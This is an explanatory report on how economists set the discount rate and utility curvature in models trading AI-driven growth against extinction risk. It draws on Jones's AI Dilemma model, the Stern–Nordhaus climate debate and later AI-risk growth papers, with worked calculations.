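# Setting the discount parameters of AI catastrophe models: market evidence or ethical judgment

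## What an AI catastrophe model calculates

An AI catastrophe model is an economic model that weighs the gains from faster growth through artificial intelligence against the risk that AI kills everyone. The user supplies the economy's growth rate without AI, a higher growth rate with it, and numbers for how much people value extra consumption, the future and being alive. The model then calculates the tolerable risk, p*, which is the largest one-off probability of extinction at which adopting AI still gives higher expected welfare than doing without it. Someone who accepts the model should adopt AI if they think the real risk is below p* and refuse it if they think the risk is higher.

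Most of the difficulty comes from two inputs: the rate at which welfare counts for less because it comes later, and the rate at which extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Some economists infer both from market behaviour, while others choose them on ethical grounds, and which approach they take can change p* substantially.

The most useful model for this report is the one built by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, because it shows how the answer depends on the inputs. Jones circulated it in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which was later published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024) in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

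### Utility and the value of being alive

Utility is a number economists use to measure how well a person fares in a given year. In these models it depends only on consumption, roughly the goods and services a person uses. Each extra dollar of consumption adds utility, but less than the dollar before it, and curvature (η) sets how fast the gain shrinks as consumption rises. If η is 1, an extra dollar adds half as much utility for someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it adds a quarter as much.

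A model can use curvature to compare dollars with other dollars, but to weigh dollars against extinction it also needs the value of a life-year (v), measured in years of average consumption. Jones uses 6 for the United States, based on a life-year worth about $250,000 and consumption of about $40,000 a person. He sets the utility of being dead at zero, so utility is zero from the date of extinction on.

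Measure consumption c as a multiple of today's average, and the utility function is

u(c) = v + ln c, when η = 1

u(c) = v + (1 − c^(1−η))/(η − 1), when η is above 1

Both give exactly v at today's consumption, where c = 1. One unit of utility is then worth one year of today's average consumption. With v = 6 and η = 2 the second formula shrinks to 7 − 1/c, and the two curves part company quickly as people get richer:

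| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility if η = 1 | Utility if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 7 |

In the right-hand column, utility is bounded, meaning it cannot exceed a ceiling however high consumption rises. Any η above 1 produces a ceiling, at v + 1/(η − 1). With η = 2, a year of life today already provides six of a possible seven units of utility, so growth can add at most one more, while extinction takes away all of them. This difference explains most of what follows about cautious and reckless models.

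### Time and survival

Pure time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At ρ = 2%, welfare 35 years from now counts for half as much as welfare today, and welfare a century from now counts for about 14% as much. A separate parameter, η, accounts for future people being richer.

The extinction hazard (h) is the yearly probability that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is only about 67%. A constant hazard has the same mathematical effect as pure time preference. If welfare t years ahead carries a weight of e^(−ρt), and the chance that anyone is around to enjoy it is e^(−ht), the product is e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the two rates add. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, points out that one could read the discount rate in Jones's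 model as a yearly extinction risk from causes other than AI.

The paper contains two models, and only the second is useful for studying discounting. In the first, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI that adds 10% a year to consumption but carries an extinction risk of, say, 1% a year. Jones shows that society should stop once a life-year is worth 10 years of consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. With η = 1, that means running the AI for 40 years and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. This answer does not depend on ρ, because the model treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, before the future begins, so discounting scales the gain and the loss by the same factor.

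### The Ramsey rule

Pure time preference and curvature meet in a formula that economists have used since Frank Ramsey's work on saving in 1928. Suppose someone gives up a little consumption today, invests it, and consumes the proceeds later. What return makes the sacrifice worth it? The later consumption counts for less because it is later, at rate ρ. It also counts for less because people will be richer by then: if consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls at rate ηg. The break-even return is the sum,

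r = ρ + ηg

With ρ = 2%, η = 2 and growth of 2% a year, r is 6%. Welfare 35 years from now then counts half as much as welfare today. Consumption will have doubled by that date, so an extra dollar will add a quarter as much welfare as it would now. That dollar is therefore worth an eighth as much as a dollar today, the same result as discounting at 6% for 35 years.

Governments use the rule to appraise public projects. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, adds a third term for catastrophic risk. In the version that its *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* describes as current, the discount rate is 3.5%, the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for the wealth effect (curvature of 1 times growth of 2%) and 1% for catastrophic risk. That last 1% resembles h but is broader. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, it can include disruption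 from natural disasters, plus a small premium because a project's costs and benefits tend to rise and fall with national income.

An AI catastrophe model discounts the lost future at ρ rather than r, because extinction destroys welfare, and welfare loses weight only at rate ρ. The Ramsey rule's r applies to extra goods at a later date. The return r still matters to these models because economists can observe it and may be able to use it to estimate ρ and η.

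### The running model

Jones's second model offers a single choice, whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g0 for ever. With AI, it grows at a faster rate gA for ever, but there is a probability p that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. (Jones writes δ for this probability, δ* for its cutoff and γ for curvature.) Jones acknowledges that the model omits the option to wait while researchers make the technology safer.

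In the full version, the population can change size, and the effective discount rate is ρ plus the death rate minus the birth rate. The running model holds population and mortality constant, so births equal deaths and the effective rate is ρ. This simplification also excludes the possibility that AI lengthens lives, which sharply raises the tolerable risk in Jones's results.

Write W(g) for the welfare of one person's place in the population, summed over all future years with each year weighted by e^(−ρt), when consumption grows at g. "Place" is the right word, since somebody new fills it whenever its occupant dies, and the sum therefore covers future generations too. The number of places multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels. Expected welfare with AI is (1 − p) × W(gA), because with probability p there is nothing. Adoption is worthwhile as long as this exceeds W(g0), and the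 break-even probability is

p* = 1 − W(g0)/W(gA)

What remains is to work out W. When η = 1, utility t years ahead is v + gt, and the discounted sum is v/ρ + g/ρ². Putting in the two growth rates and tidying up gives

p* = (gA − g0)/(vρ + gA)

When η is above 1, utility starts at v and climbs towards its ceiling. The sum is easiest to read as the welfare of living at the ceiling for ever, less the shortfall on the way up:

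W(g) = (v + 1/(η−1))/ρ − (1/(η−1))/(ρ + (η−1)g)

Faster growth affects only the second term. It closes the gap to the ceiling sooner, and can do nothing more.

### The baseline: 4.9%

The baseline takes ρ = 2%, η = 2 and v = 6, with growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% with it. The lower rate is well supported, since US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). The 10% is a generous guess that Jones chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt, but it is not absurd. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones showed simulations of very rapid automation in which growth climbs from 2% a year to as high as 13% by 2055.

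With these numbers the ceiling is 7, and living at it for ever is worth 7/0.02 = 350 years of today's average consumption. Without AI the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so W(g0) is 325. With AI the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so W(gA) is 341.7. Then

p* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

which matches the figure in Jones's table. Put another way, AI offers a gain of 16.7 and puts 341.7 at stake, and the first is 4.9% of the second. A planner who accepts these inputs would take a 4% chance of ending humanity for growth of 10% a year, and would turn down a 6% chance.

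If AI made consumption unlimited on the first day, the shortfall would vanish and W would be 350, but the tolerable risk p* would rise only to 7.1%. With η = 1, utility has no upper limit, and the formula for that case gives a tolerable risk of 36% from 10% growth alone. Jones reports 35% because he sets η at 1.01.

These calculations assume that a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones concedes that many people would disagree, and that adopting their view could lower the cutoffs. Changing ρ or η would not capture their objection, because it is an objection to using expected welfare at all.

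### Why ρ and η are harder to pin down than growth

Statisticians can measure past growth from national accounts and eventually check growth forecasts against what happened, but they cannot check ρ and η this way. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, calls growth a "straightforwardly empirical" parameter and the other two matters of "evaluative uncertainty". Market data provide at best one return, r, which is not enough to identify both ρ and η. With growth of 2%, a return of 6% fits ρ = 2% and η = 2, ρ = 0 and η = 3, or ρ = 4% and η = 1. Separate evidence on η would distinguish between these pairs, but in the standard model η represents dislike of risk, of inequality between people alive today and of inequality between generations, and a person can hold quite different views on each. Even perfect measurements of these preferences would only show how people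 trade off their own present against their own future, leaving open whether a planner should treat unborn generations that way. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed academics who had published on discounting and found recommendations from 0 to 8% a year for ρ and from 0 to 5 for η. The same experts' growth forecasts ranged from −2% to 5%, but future data will resolve that disagreement.

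## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

Economists argued about ρ and η for years before anyone put them into a model of AI. They argued mostly about climate change, where people pay now to prevent damage spread over centuries. Rates inferred from market behaviour are called "descriptive", and rates chosen on ethical grounds are called "prescriptive". These labels come from a chapter by Kenneth Arrow, William Cline, Joseph Stiglitz and three co-authors in the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Discounting*, part of the IPCC's following report, puts prescriptive rates at around 2–3% a year after inflation and descriptive rates at 6% or more.

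Arrow and his co-authors on the chapter disagreed about which approach was right. He later wrote that talking to them had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement". In its *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC called the choice of discount rate a question of values as well as technique, and expected it to remain "an unresolved question in economics".

In a 1992 book, Cline set ρ at zero, η at 1.5 and growth at 1%, which gives a discount rate of 1.5%, and called for strong early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, argued for a much higher rate and slower cuts. The same argument broke out again in 2006. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, describes Cline's formulation and Nicholas Stern's as essentially identical.

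### The two sets of numbers

Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, led a review of climate economics for the British government. The Stern Review (2006) estimated that unchecked warming would be equivalent to losing at least 5% of world consumption every year, forever, and perhaps as much as 20%. It put the cost of avoiding the worst of this at about 1% of GDP a year. Most earlier economic studies had recommended modest cuts at first and larger ones later. Most economists who looked into the difference traced it to the discount rate.

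In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's case for immediate action depended decisively on a near-zero ρ combined with a particular utility function. He chose his own ρ and η so that his model would reproduce actual returns on capital.

| | ρ | η | Growth | Discount rate r | Value today of $100 of damage in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
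| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $0.41 |

Stern's 0.1% is an extinction hazard, h, the yearly chance that humanity does not survive. It includes no impatience, because he held that a person's date of birth gives no reason to count their welfare for less. A hazard of 0.1% a year implies a 90% chance that humanity lasts another century.

The difference in ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates, although people often describe the dispute as one about ρ. The other 2.7 points come from ηg, because Nordhaus both expected faster growth and chose a higher η.

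Weitzman uses a simple project to show a further effect of setting η at 1. Suppose the world can spend 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP a century from now. The avoided loss grows with the economy at rate g and is discounted at rate r, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 5 × e^(100(g − r)). Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (η − 1)g. When η is 1, only ρ is left, so if ρ is near zero, a given share of GDP counts almost equally at any date, however rich people become. The project returns 4.5 times its cost with Stern's numbers, but only about a tenth of its cost with a growth rate of 2% and a discount rate of 6%.

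Nordhaus used a stranger example to make the same feature look absurd. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onward, forever. Nordhaus calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of one year's world consumption to remove it. With η = 1, losing 0.1% of consumption lowers utility by 0.001 units a year. Discounted at 0.1% a year, a perpetual stream of such losses adds up to 1 unit, and the two-century delay reduces that to about 0.82 units, which is also the utility lost by giving up 56% of one year's consumption.

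It is less clear how much the example proves. The loss is tiny in any one year but never ends, and someone who thinks that people in 2500 matter as much as people today might think preventing it is worth the expense. The example does show how far Stern's values shift the weight of a calculation into the distant future. At a net rate of 0.1%, half the total weight falls more than 690 years ahead, on economies about which we know almost nothing.

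### Three runs of the DICE model

Nordhaus then put the competing parameters into his own model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). DICE links a growing world economy to a simple model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces production. The model searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest discounted welfare. The carbon price that would bring about those cuts is a convenient measure of how urgent the policy is.

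| Parameters in the run | ρ | η | Carbon price in 2015, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own | 1.5% | 2 | $35 |
| Stern's | 0.1% | 1 | $360 |
| Stern's ρ, with η raised to match market returns | 0.1% | 2.25 | $36 |

These prices are per ton of carbon, in 2005 dollars. They equal roughly $10, $98 and $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, the unit more common now. With Nordhaus's parameters, the price per ton of carbon rises to $85 by 2050 and $206 by 2100, the gradual "policy ramp" that most climate economists favoured at the time.

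Changing to Stern's parameters multiplies the starting price by ten with no change in the climate science. That much supported what the critics already suspected. The run that keeps Stern's near-zero ρ is more interesting. Nordhaus raised η until the model's return on capital was again close to the observed one, and the carbon price fell back almost exactly to where it had started. (With growth fixed at 2%, the Ramsey rule would give only 4.6% for this pair. DICE works out growth for itself, and growth changes with the parameters, so the simple formula is only a guide.)

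Treating generations equally does not, by itself, justify urgent climate action. A planner can refuse to discount anyone's welfare and still oppose urgent action, reasoning that people in 2100 will be several times richer and a dollar will do them less good. Someone who wants Stern's policy needs both a low ρ and a low η, or another reason to think that growth will not make up for the damage. The run also shows why Nordhaus did not need to insist on the exact pair he used. Climate damage in DICE is lost consumption, which is discounted at r, so pairs that produce similar returns produce similar policies. This equivalence does not hold for extinction, because a model discounts the welfare of lost generations at ρ alone.

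Stern replied that a high η also has implications outside climate policy. Beard and Kaczmarek reproduce part of the exchange in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Nordhaus had described η as aversion to economic inequality between generations, and Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor asked what that aversion would mean if he applied it to people alive today. If one person has five times the resources of another and η is 3, a dollar is worth 5³ = 125 times as much to the poorer person, so a transfer would be worthwhile even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way. They asked whether Nordhaus supported redistribution on that scale. With the η of 2.25 in the recalibrated run, the tolerable loss is still about 97%.

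Stern's η is no easier to defend by this test. With η = 1, a transfer between the same two people is worthwhile until 80% of the money disappears, which is also far beyond what most governments attempt. Weitzman accuses Stern of inconsistency. The Review emphasizes the harm warming will do to the world's poor, which suggests strong aversion to inequality and a high η, but its formal analysis uses a value at the bottom of the usual range. A higher value would have undone the case for immediate action.

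Beard and Kaczmarek think both sides combine two questions in η. In their view, η should measure only how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which is a factual question, and any further concern for equality between generations should go into ρ. This would separate the two questions, but it would also make ρ depend on expected growth, which economists normally treat as independent of ρ.

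### The case for using market returns

Nordhaus's best argument is that the money could do more for future people if it were invested elsewhere. If other investments in the economy earn 5.5% a year, a dollar left in them for a century grows to about $245. A dollar spent on a climate project that returns 1.4% a year, just enough to pass Stern's test, produces about $4 of benefit over the same period. A government that chose the climate project to help people a century from now would leave them $241 worse off. The alternatives also include education and public health in poorer countries, which Weitzman points out often return well over 10%.

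Nordhaus was asking how climate policy could improve on the world's current path, given how people save. His argument does not depend on that saving being fair or wise, and he said explicitly that he was not using DICE to claim that the existing distribution of income over time or between countries is just.

Investing money for future generations instead of spending it on a climate project helps them only if the money reaches them. Somebody has to invest the dollar, and every government and household over the next hundred years has to resist spending it. No institution could guarantee this, so in practice the choice is often between the climate project and present consumption. Compensation also has to be possible. Weitzman concedes that it is difficult to imagine what savings could substitute for a natural world transformed by extreme warming. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

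Nordhaus's other main argument is that people reveal how they weigh the present against the future when they save, borrow and invest, and that an economist who sets those choices aside substitutes a private moral view for the public's. He accused the Review of adopting the viewpoint of a world planner and perhaps "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". Weitzman makes the point more gently, saying that economists are supposed to distinguish their own taste for apples over oranges from other people's. He thinks the Review would have been more persuasive if it had tried in good faith to infer the public's ρ.

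Critics also worked out how much people would save if they really had Stern's preferences. In Weitzman's version, a family lives off its wealth and saves a share s of its income. Its consumption then grows at g = s × r, and putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

s = (r − ρ)/(ηr)

With ρ near zero and η at 1, the optimal savings rate s is close to 100% whatever the return, far more than people save. With Nordhaus's values, the formula gives 36%.

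The 100% figure is less damaging to Stern than it looks, because it comes from a model in which saving is the only source of growth. In most growth theory, growth comes from technical progress instead. If progress makes future people richer even without extra saving, further sacrifice on their behalf soon becomes hard to justify. In a standard model with technical progress, where capital earns about 30% of national income, Stern's preferences imply saving a little under 30% of income. Most rich countries save less than that, but several Asian economies have saved more.

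### The case against them

Market returns come from the decisions of living people about their own money. A worker who saves too little for retirement suffers for it decades later, but when a generation discounts the welfare of people who will be born in 2150, those people suffer from a decision they had no say in. They cannot bid in any market, so no interest rate reflects what they would pay to avoid the damage. Markets also weight people by wealth, so someone with a million dollars invested influences the rate of return far more than someone with none.

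A defender of the descriptive approach could answer that parents care about their descendants, and that the saving economists observe includes their bequests. But a bequest reflects what one family wants for its own heirs, with its own money, and is weak evidence of what a citizen would support as a policy for everyone, when others will contribute too and most beneficiaries are strangers.

In *Ethics, equity and the economics of climate change paper 2* (2014), Stern calls using market evidence to set discount parameters "fatally flawed". He also rejects a second way of avoiding the ethical argument, assuming that past government decisions were optimal and inferring the values that would justify them, because he finds the results too sensitive to the assumptions. That leaves Stern's original approach of arguing explicitly about how to weigh people's interests.

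The descriptive approach also involves moral choices. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, lists three: who counts as a member of the society being described, how to describe each member's discounting, and how to combine the individual rates into one. Leaving out children, foreigners or future people is a moral choice because their interests are at stake. An economist who reports a market rate accepts one set of these choices without arguing for it.

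Baum's point does not justify any particular prescriptive number, and it does not answer the argument from forgone investment. If a better-paying investment is available and its proceeds will reach the future, a person who cares about the future should choose it, whatever their ethics. Market returns are good evidence about which investments are available, but much weaker evidence about how much the welfare of one generation should count against another's.

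### Weitzman's middle position

Weitzman agreed with the critics about Stern's parameters. He guessed that most economists would accept a "trio of twos", with ρ at 2%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 6%. The running model's baseline uses the same ρ and η, and the same growth rate without AI.

But he doubted that anyone could be sure of 6%, and he showed that honest doubt pulls the rate down a long way. Give Stern's 1.4% and the conventional 6% equal chances of being right. The tempting thing is to split the difference and use 3.7%. That is a mistake, because what matters is the present value that each rate produces:

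- At 1.4%, a dollar of damage in a century is worth 24.7 cents today.
- At 6%, it is worth 0.25 cents.
- The average is about 12.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%.

The low rate dominates the average because the high rate reduces distant damage to almost nothing. This effect strengthens with time, so the right rate is close to 3.7% over a few years and approaches 1.4% over many centuries. Weitzman concluded that rates of perhaps 2–4% were reasonable for damage a century away, which would support a policy between Stern's and Nordhaus's.

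The calculation treats the dispute as uncertainty about a fact, with one correct rate that each side is equally likely to have found. That suits disagreement about future growth or returns, but it is more questionable for disagreement about what people owe their descendants, because Stern and Nordhaus were partly answering different questions and no later discovery could show that one of them was right.

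Weitzman suggested, more radically, that the discount rate had distracted everyone from the real problem. From the IPCC's projections at the time, he put the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century at very roughly 3%. He thought it better to ask how much insurance to buy against a ruinous outcome than how to smooth consumption between a rich present and a richer future. To support this, he showed that when economists have to estimate the variability of growth from limited data, extreme collapses remain likely enough that, at least with the usual utility functions, the expected value of one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Raising ρ does not help, because any positive fraction of an infinite value is still infinite.

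Weitzman recommended tightening policy gradually and doing serious research into early warning signs and emergency responses, rather than spending everything on prevention. He suspected that fear of catastrophe was the real motive behind the Review, and that Stern had let it in "through the back door" by choosing low values of ρ and η. He suggested that Stern's policy, if correct, might be right for the wrong reasons. The same warning applies to any catastrophe model. Someone worried about disaster can get a cautious answer by adjusting the discount rate, but it is more honest to put the disaster into the model and argue about its probability.

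### What later work changed

A decade after the Review, Kelleher and Wagner (2018) could still write that the controversy "rages on". By then specialists had a better idea of where the profession stood. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, roughly 200 experts gave separate numbers for each component:

| | Mean | Median | Stern | Nordhaus, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
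| η | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Growth | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 1.4% | about 5.5% |

The experts' most common answer for ρ was zero, though a minority with high values raised the mean. Their overall discount rates were much closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's, and more than three-quarters said they could accept 2%. When asked how governments should balance ethical considerations against market evidence, they gave the ethical side about 60% of the weight on average, and they did not divide into two camps over method.

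The surveyed economists' answers fit the Ramsey rule poorly. Their mean inputs imply a rate of 1.1% + 1.35 × 1.7% = 3.4%, over a percentage point above the mean rate they recommended. Many said the simple rule omits important factors, such as uncertainty about growth and the increasing scarcity of natural goods. A committed descriptivist need not be persuaded by any of these answers, since on that view the public's preferences should determine the rate, and a poll of economists doesn't measure them.

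Philosophers have questioned whether the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" are enough. In *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Kelleher distinguishes five approaches to the social discount rate, rejects two, and argues that the remaining three are compatible to some degree.

Nordhaus has changed the discount parameters in DICE several times. In the 1990s he used a ρ of 3% and an η of 1. By 2007 he had moved to 1.5% and 2, and by 2016 to 1.5% and 1.45. In DICE-2023, which he published with Lint Barrage in 2024, ρ is 0.1% and η is 0.95, almost exactly the values he had criticised Stern for using. The resulting discount rate is still about 4.5% in the near term, because Barrage and Nordhaus add 2.5 percentage points for the riskiness of climate investments. Across these versions, Nordhaus changed ρ and η but kept the return near what he took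 the market evidence to show.

The split in DICE-2023 between a 0.1% rate of pure time preference and a risk premium hardly matters for climate policy, but it matters a great deal for an extinction model. DICE-2023 applies the premium to future welfare as if it were part of time preference, which makes the effective ρ about 2.6%. Anyone who copies the 0.1% into a model of AI risk without the premium will be using Stern's rate while attributing it to Nordhaus.

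## What the published AI models assume

Economists who weigh the economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction usually spend only a line or two on the discount rate and say more about the curvature of the utility function. How much these parameters matter depends partly on the question being studied, which varies among the main papers.

Jones has written two of these models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), his follow-up to *The AI Dilemma*, he assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner calculate tolerable risks for a wide grid of parameter values ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends humanity). In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes extinction more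 or less likely in the long run. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask when to adopt a technology whose harm may be irreversible.

| Model | Question | ρ, and the reason given | η, and the reason given | Extinction hazard | Value of being alive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2024 | What one-off risk is worth taking for faster growth? | 2% with constant population (1% net of births, plus 1% mortality); no reason | 1.01, 2 and 3; "a large literature in macroeconomics" | One-off, at adoption | From the VSL | ρ: convention without argument. η: range |
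| Jones, 2025 | What share of GDP should go on reducing the risk? | 1% (yearly factor of 0.99); no reason | 2; "more conventional" | One-off, about ten years ahead, lower with spending | From the VSL | Convention without argument |
| Growiec and Prettner, 2026 | How much risk is tolerable, and what is avoiding it worth? | 0.2% to 5%, usually 3%; "realistic, historically justified range" | 0.7 to 2, usually 1.5; empirical estimates | Immediate, delayed, or rising with consumption | From a subsistence level of consumption | ρ: range. η: range, defended descriptively |
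| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Does faster technology raise or lower long-run risk? | Any positive rate; 2% in the simulation, a "central" estimate | Above 1; 1.5 in the simulation, with empirical estimates cited | Yearly, rising with technology and falling with safety efforts | From estimates of the value of a life-year | ρ: range, then convention. η: descriptive |
| Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024 | When should society adopt a risky technology? | Not assessed | Not assessed | Damage that may be irreversible | Not assessed | Not assessed |

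### The reasons for ρ

The 1% in *The AI Dilemma* is ρ minus the birth rate, not ρ alone. Adding a mortality rate of 1% gives the running model's 2%. Jones gives no reason for the 1%. In one variant he lowers the 2% total to 0.55%, to see what happens when a planner puts more weight on future generations. He needed a total above 0.5%, because AI halves mortality in the variant and welfare with AI would otherwise be infinite.

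In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.99, which means a ρ of about 1%. He tests his conclusions with 10 million simulations, drawing five uncertain inputs at random, including the size of the risk and the value of a life. He keeps the discount factor and η fixed in every run.

That omission matters less here than it would in the earlier paper. Jones takes the whole value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of average consumption, from the VSL, which already reflects any discounting people apply to their own later years. He uses the 0.99 discount factor only to discount that value over the decade before the danger arrives, so lowering ρ from 1% to 0.1% would raise the stakes by less than 10%. The paper's baseline also puts no value on the welfare of future generations, which was the subject of the debate between Stern and Nordhaus.

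Growiec and Prettner try four values of ρ, from 0.2% to 5%, so readers who disagree with their preferred 3% can see results for other values. They call 3% "reasonable" in one place and "moderate" in another, but cite no estimates to support it. When they count total rather than average welfare, their rate is net of population growth, so 3% would mean a ρ of 4% if the population grew at 1% a year.

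They also let ρ stand for many things, including short-sightedness, fear of death and fear of human extinction. They suggest that if society gives extinction more weight than its true probability warrants, the extra weight would add to ρ. This works for people who overestimate the danger, since a higher hazard and a higher ρ have the same effect in the model. But if people think extinction is worse than the model allows, raising ρ has the opposite of the intended effect, because it makes the planner care less about the distant future and so more willing to accept extinction later.

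Two less formal pieces do give reasons. Houlden, extending Jones's model, discounts future welfare at 2–4% because this roughly matches American and British government practice, and notes that longtermists might prefer less than 1%. But governments mostly apply those rates to goods, and more than half of the British Treasury's 3.5% reflects expected growth, which is no reason to discount welfare. In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner wrote that "most people generally have a positive rate of pure time preference", a descriptive argument open to the usual objections.

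### The reasons for η

Growiec and Prettner defend η better. They cite several empirical studies and prefer 1.5 because most of the estimates lie above 1. They keep 0.7 and 1 in the grid partly because a few political leaders or company heads may end up deciding for everyone, and they suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. That reason concerns who might decide rather than what a benevolent planner should do.

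Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite estimates of η above 1, and say they concentrate on that case partly "because it generates the important results". Jones appeals to what macroeconomists usually assume, but he also doubts low values because of what they imply. In his model, if η is 1 or below, it is optimal to accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He calls this "unappealing". This is the closest any of these authors comes to a prescriptive argument, because it judges the conclusion rather than citing evidence about behaviour.

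The empirical estimates come from individuals' ordinary choices, such as how much to save or work. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's wish to smooth consumption over time may reveal little about how cautious humanity should be about extinction. They describe applying this kind of utility function to that question as "uncharted territory".

### Why faster technology might lower the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that their main result holds for a planner with any discount rate. If so, people who disagree about ρ could still agree on whether slowing technology down makes humanity safer.

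The argument starts with the risk from existing technology. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year, even if no one invents anything new. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard h over all future years. The chance that humanity never destroys itself is e^(−X), so if X is 0.43, that chance is 65%.

With faster progress, the world passes through each level of technology sooner and spends fewer years exposed to that level's dangers. If technology advanced twice as fast forever, with the hazard at each level unchanged, X would halve and a 65% chance of survival would become 81%. Stopping progress would eventually be fatal, because the hazard would stay above zero forever and X would be infinite. Going back would not help either. If the world returned to its condition in 1924, an example Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, the yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity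 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

All of this assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero. That needs explaining, because new technology has arguably made the world more dangerous. The proposed explanation is that people spend more on safety as they get richer.

In the model, technology A grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x that they actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

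h = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much restraint reduces it. The planner keeps giving up consumption until the last 1% costs as much welfare as it saves. The cost is proportional to C^(1−η). The saving is proportional to βhV, where V is the value of humanity's future. Setting the two equal gives

h = C^(1−η)/(βV)

If η is 2 and V stays the same, the hazard the planner accepts is inversely proportional to consumption, so a society twice as rich accepts half the hazard. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, while extinction would be at least as bad for them as before.

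A poor society, by contrast, has urgent uses for everything it produces and a less valuable future to protect, so the planner at first gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner starts making sacrifices and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the rise and fall of pollution as countries get richer. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. Expecting faster growth also makes the future more valuable today, which can justify more caution immediately.

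They illustrate the curve with ρ = 2%, η = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. The simulation can be read as starting in 1949, which makes the present year 75, when the hazard is set at about 0.1% a year to match Stern's figure. The hazard peaks around year 100, and humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

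### What the result needs

Long-run survival is possible only if η, the curvature of utility, is above 1. If η is exactly 1, the value of the future keeps growing with consumption and the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite. If η is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero. In both cases catastrophe is eventually certain even if the planner acts optimally, and with η below 1 faster technological progress can bring it sooner. The result is therefore much less sensitive to ρ than to η.

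Restraint must also be powerful enough that β exceeds α, which means that a society with better technology could keep its old level of consumption, spend all the extra output on safety, and end up safer than before. This may be true of pandemics, where richer countries can afford better surveillance and vaccines. The authors assume the condition without showing that it holds, and whether it holds for AI more capable than its overseers is an open question.

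The acceleration must also apply to safeguards as well as dangerous technology, so an argument for speeding up technology in general does not support speeding up AI alone. Suppose dangerous technology improves while safeguards follow their own timetable. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is A/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of time, X is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of lasting, but if A grows like time to the power 1.5, X is infinite.

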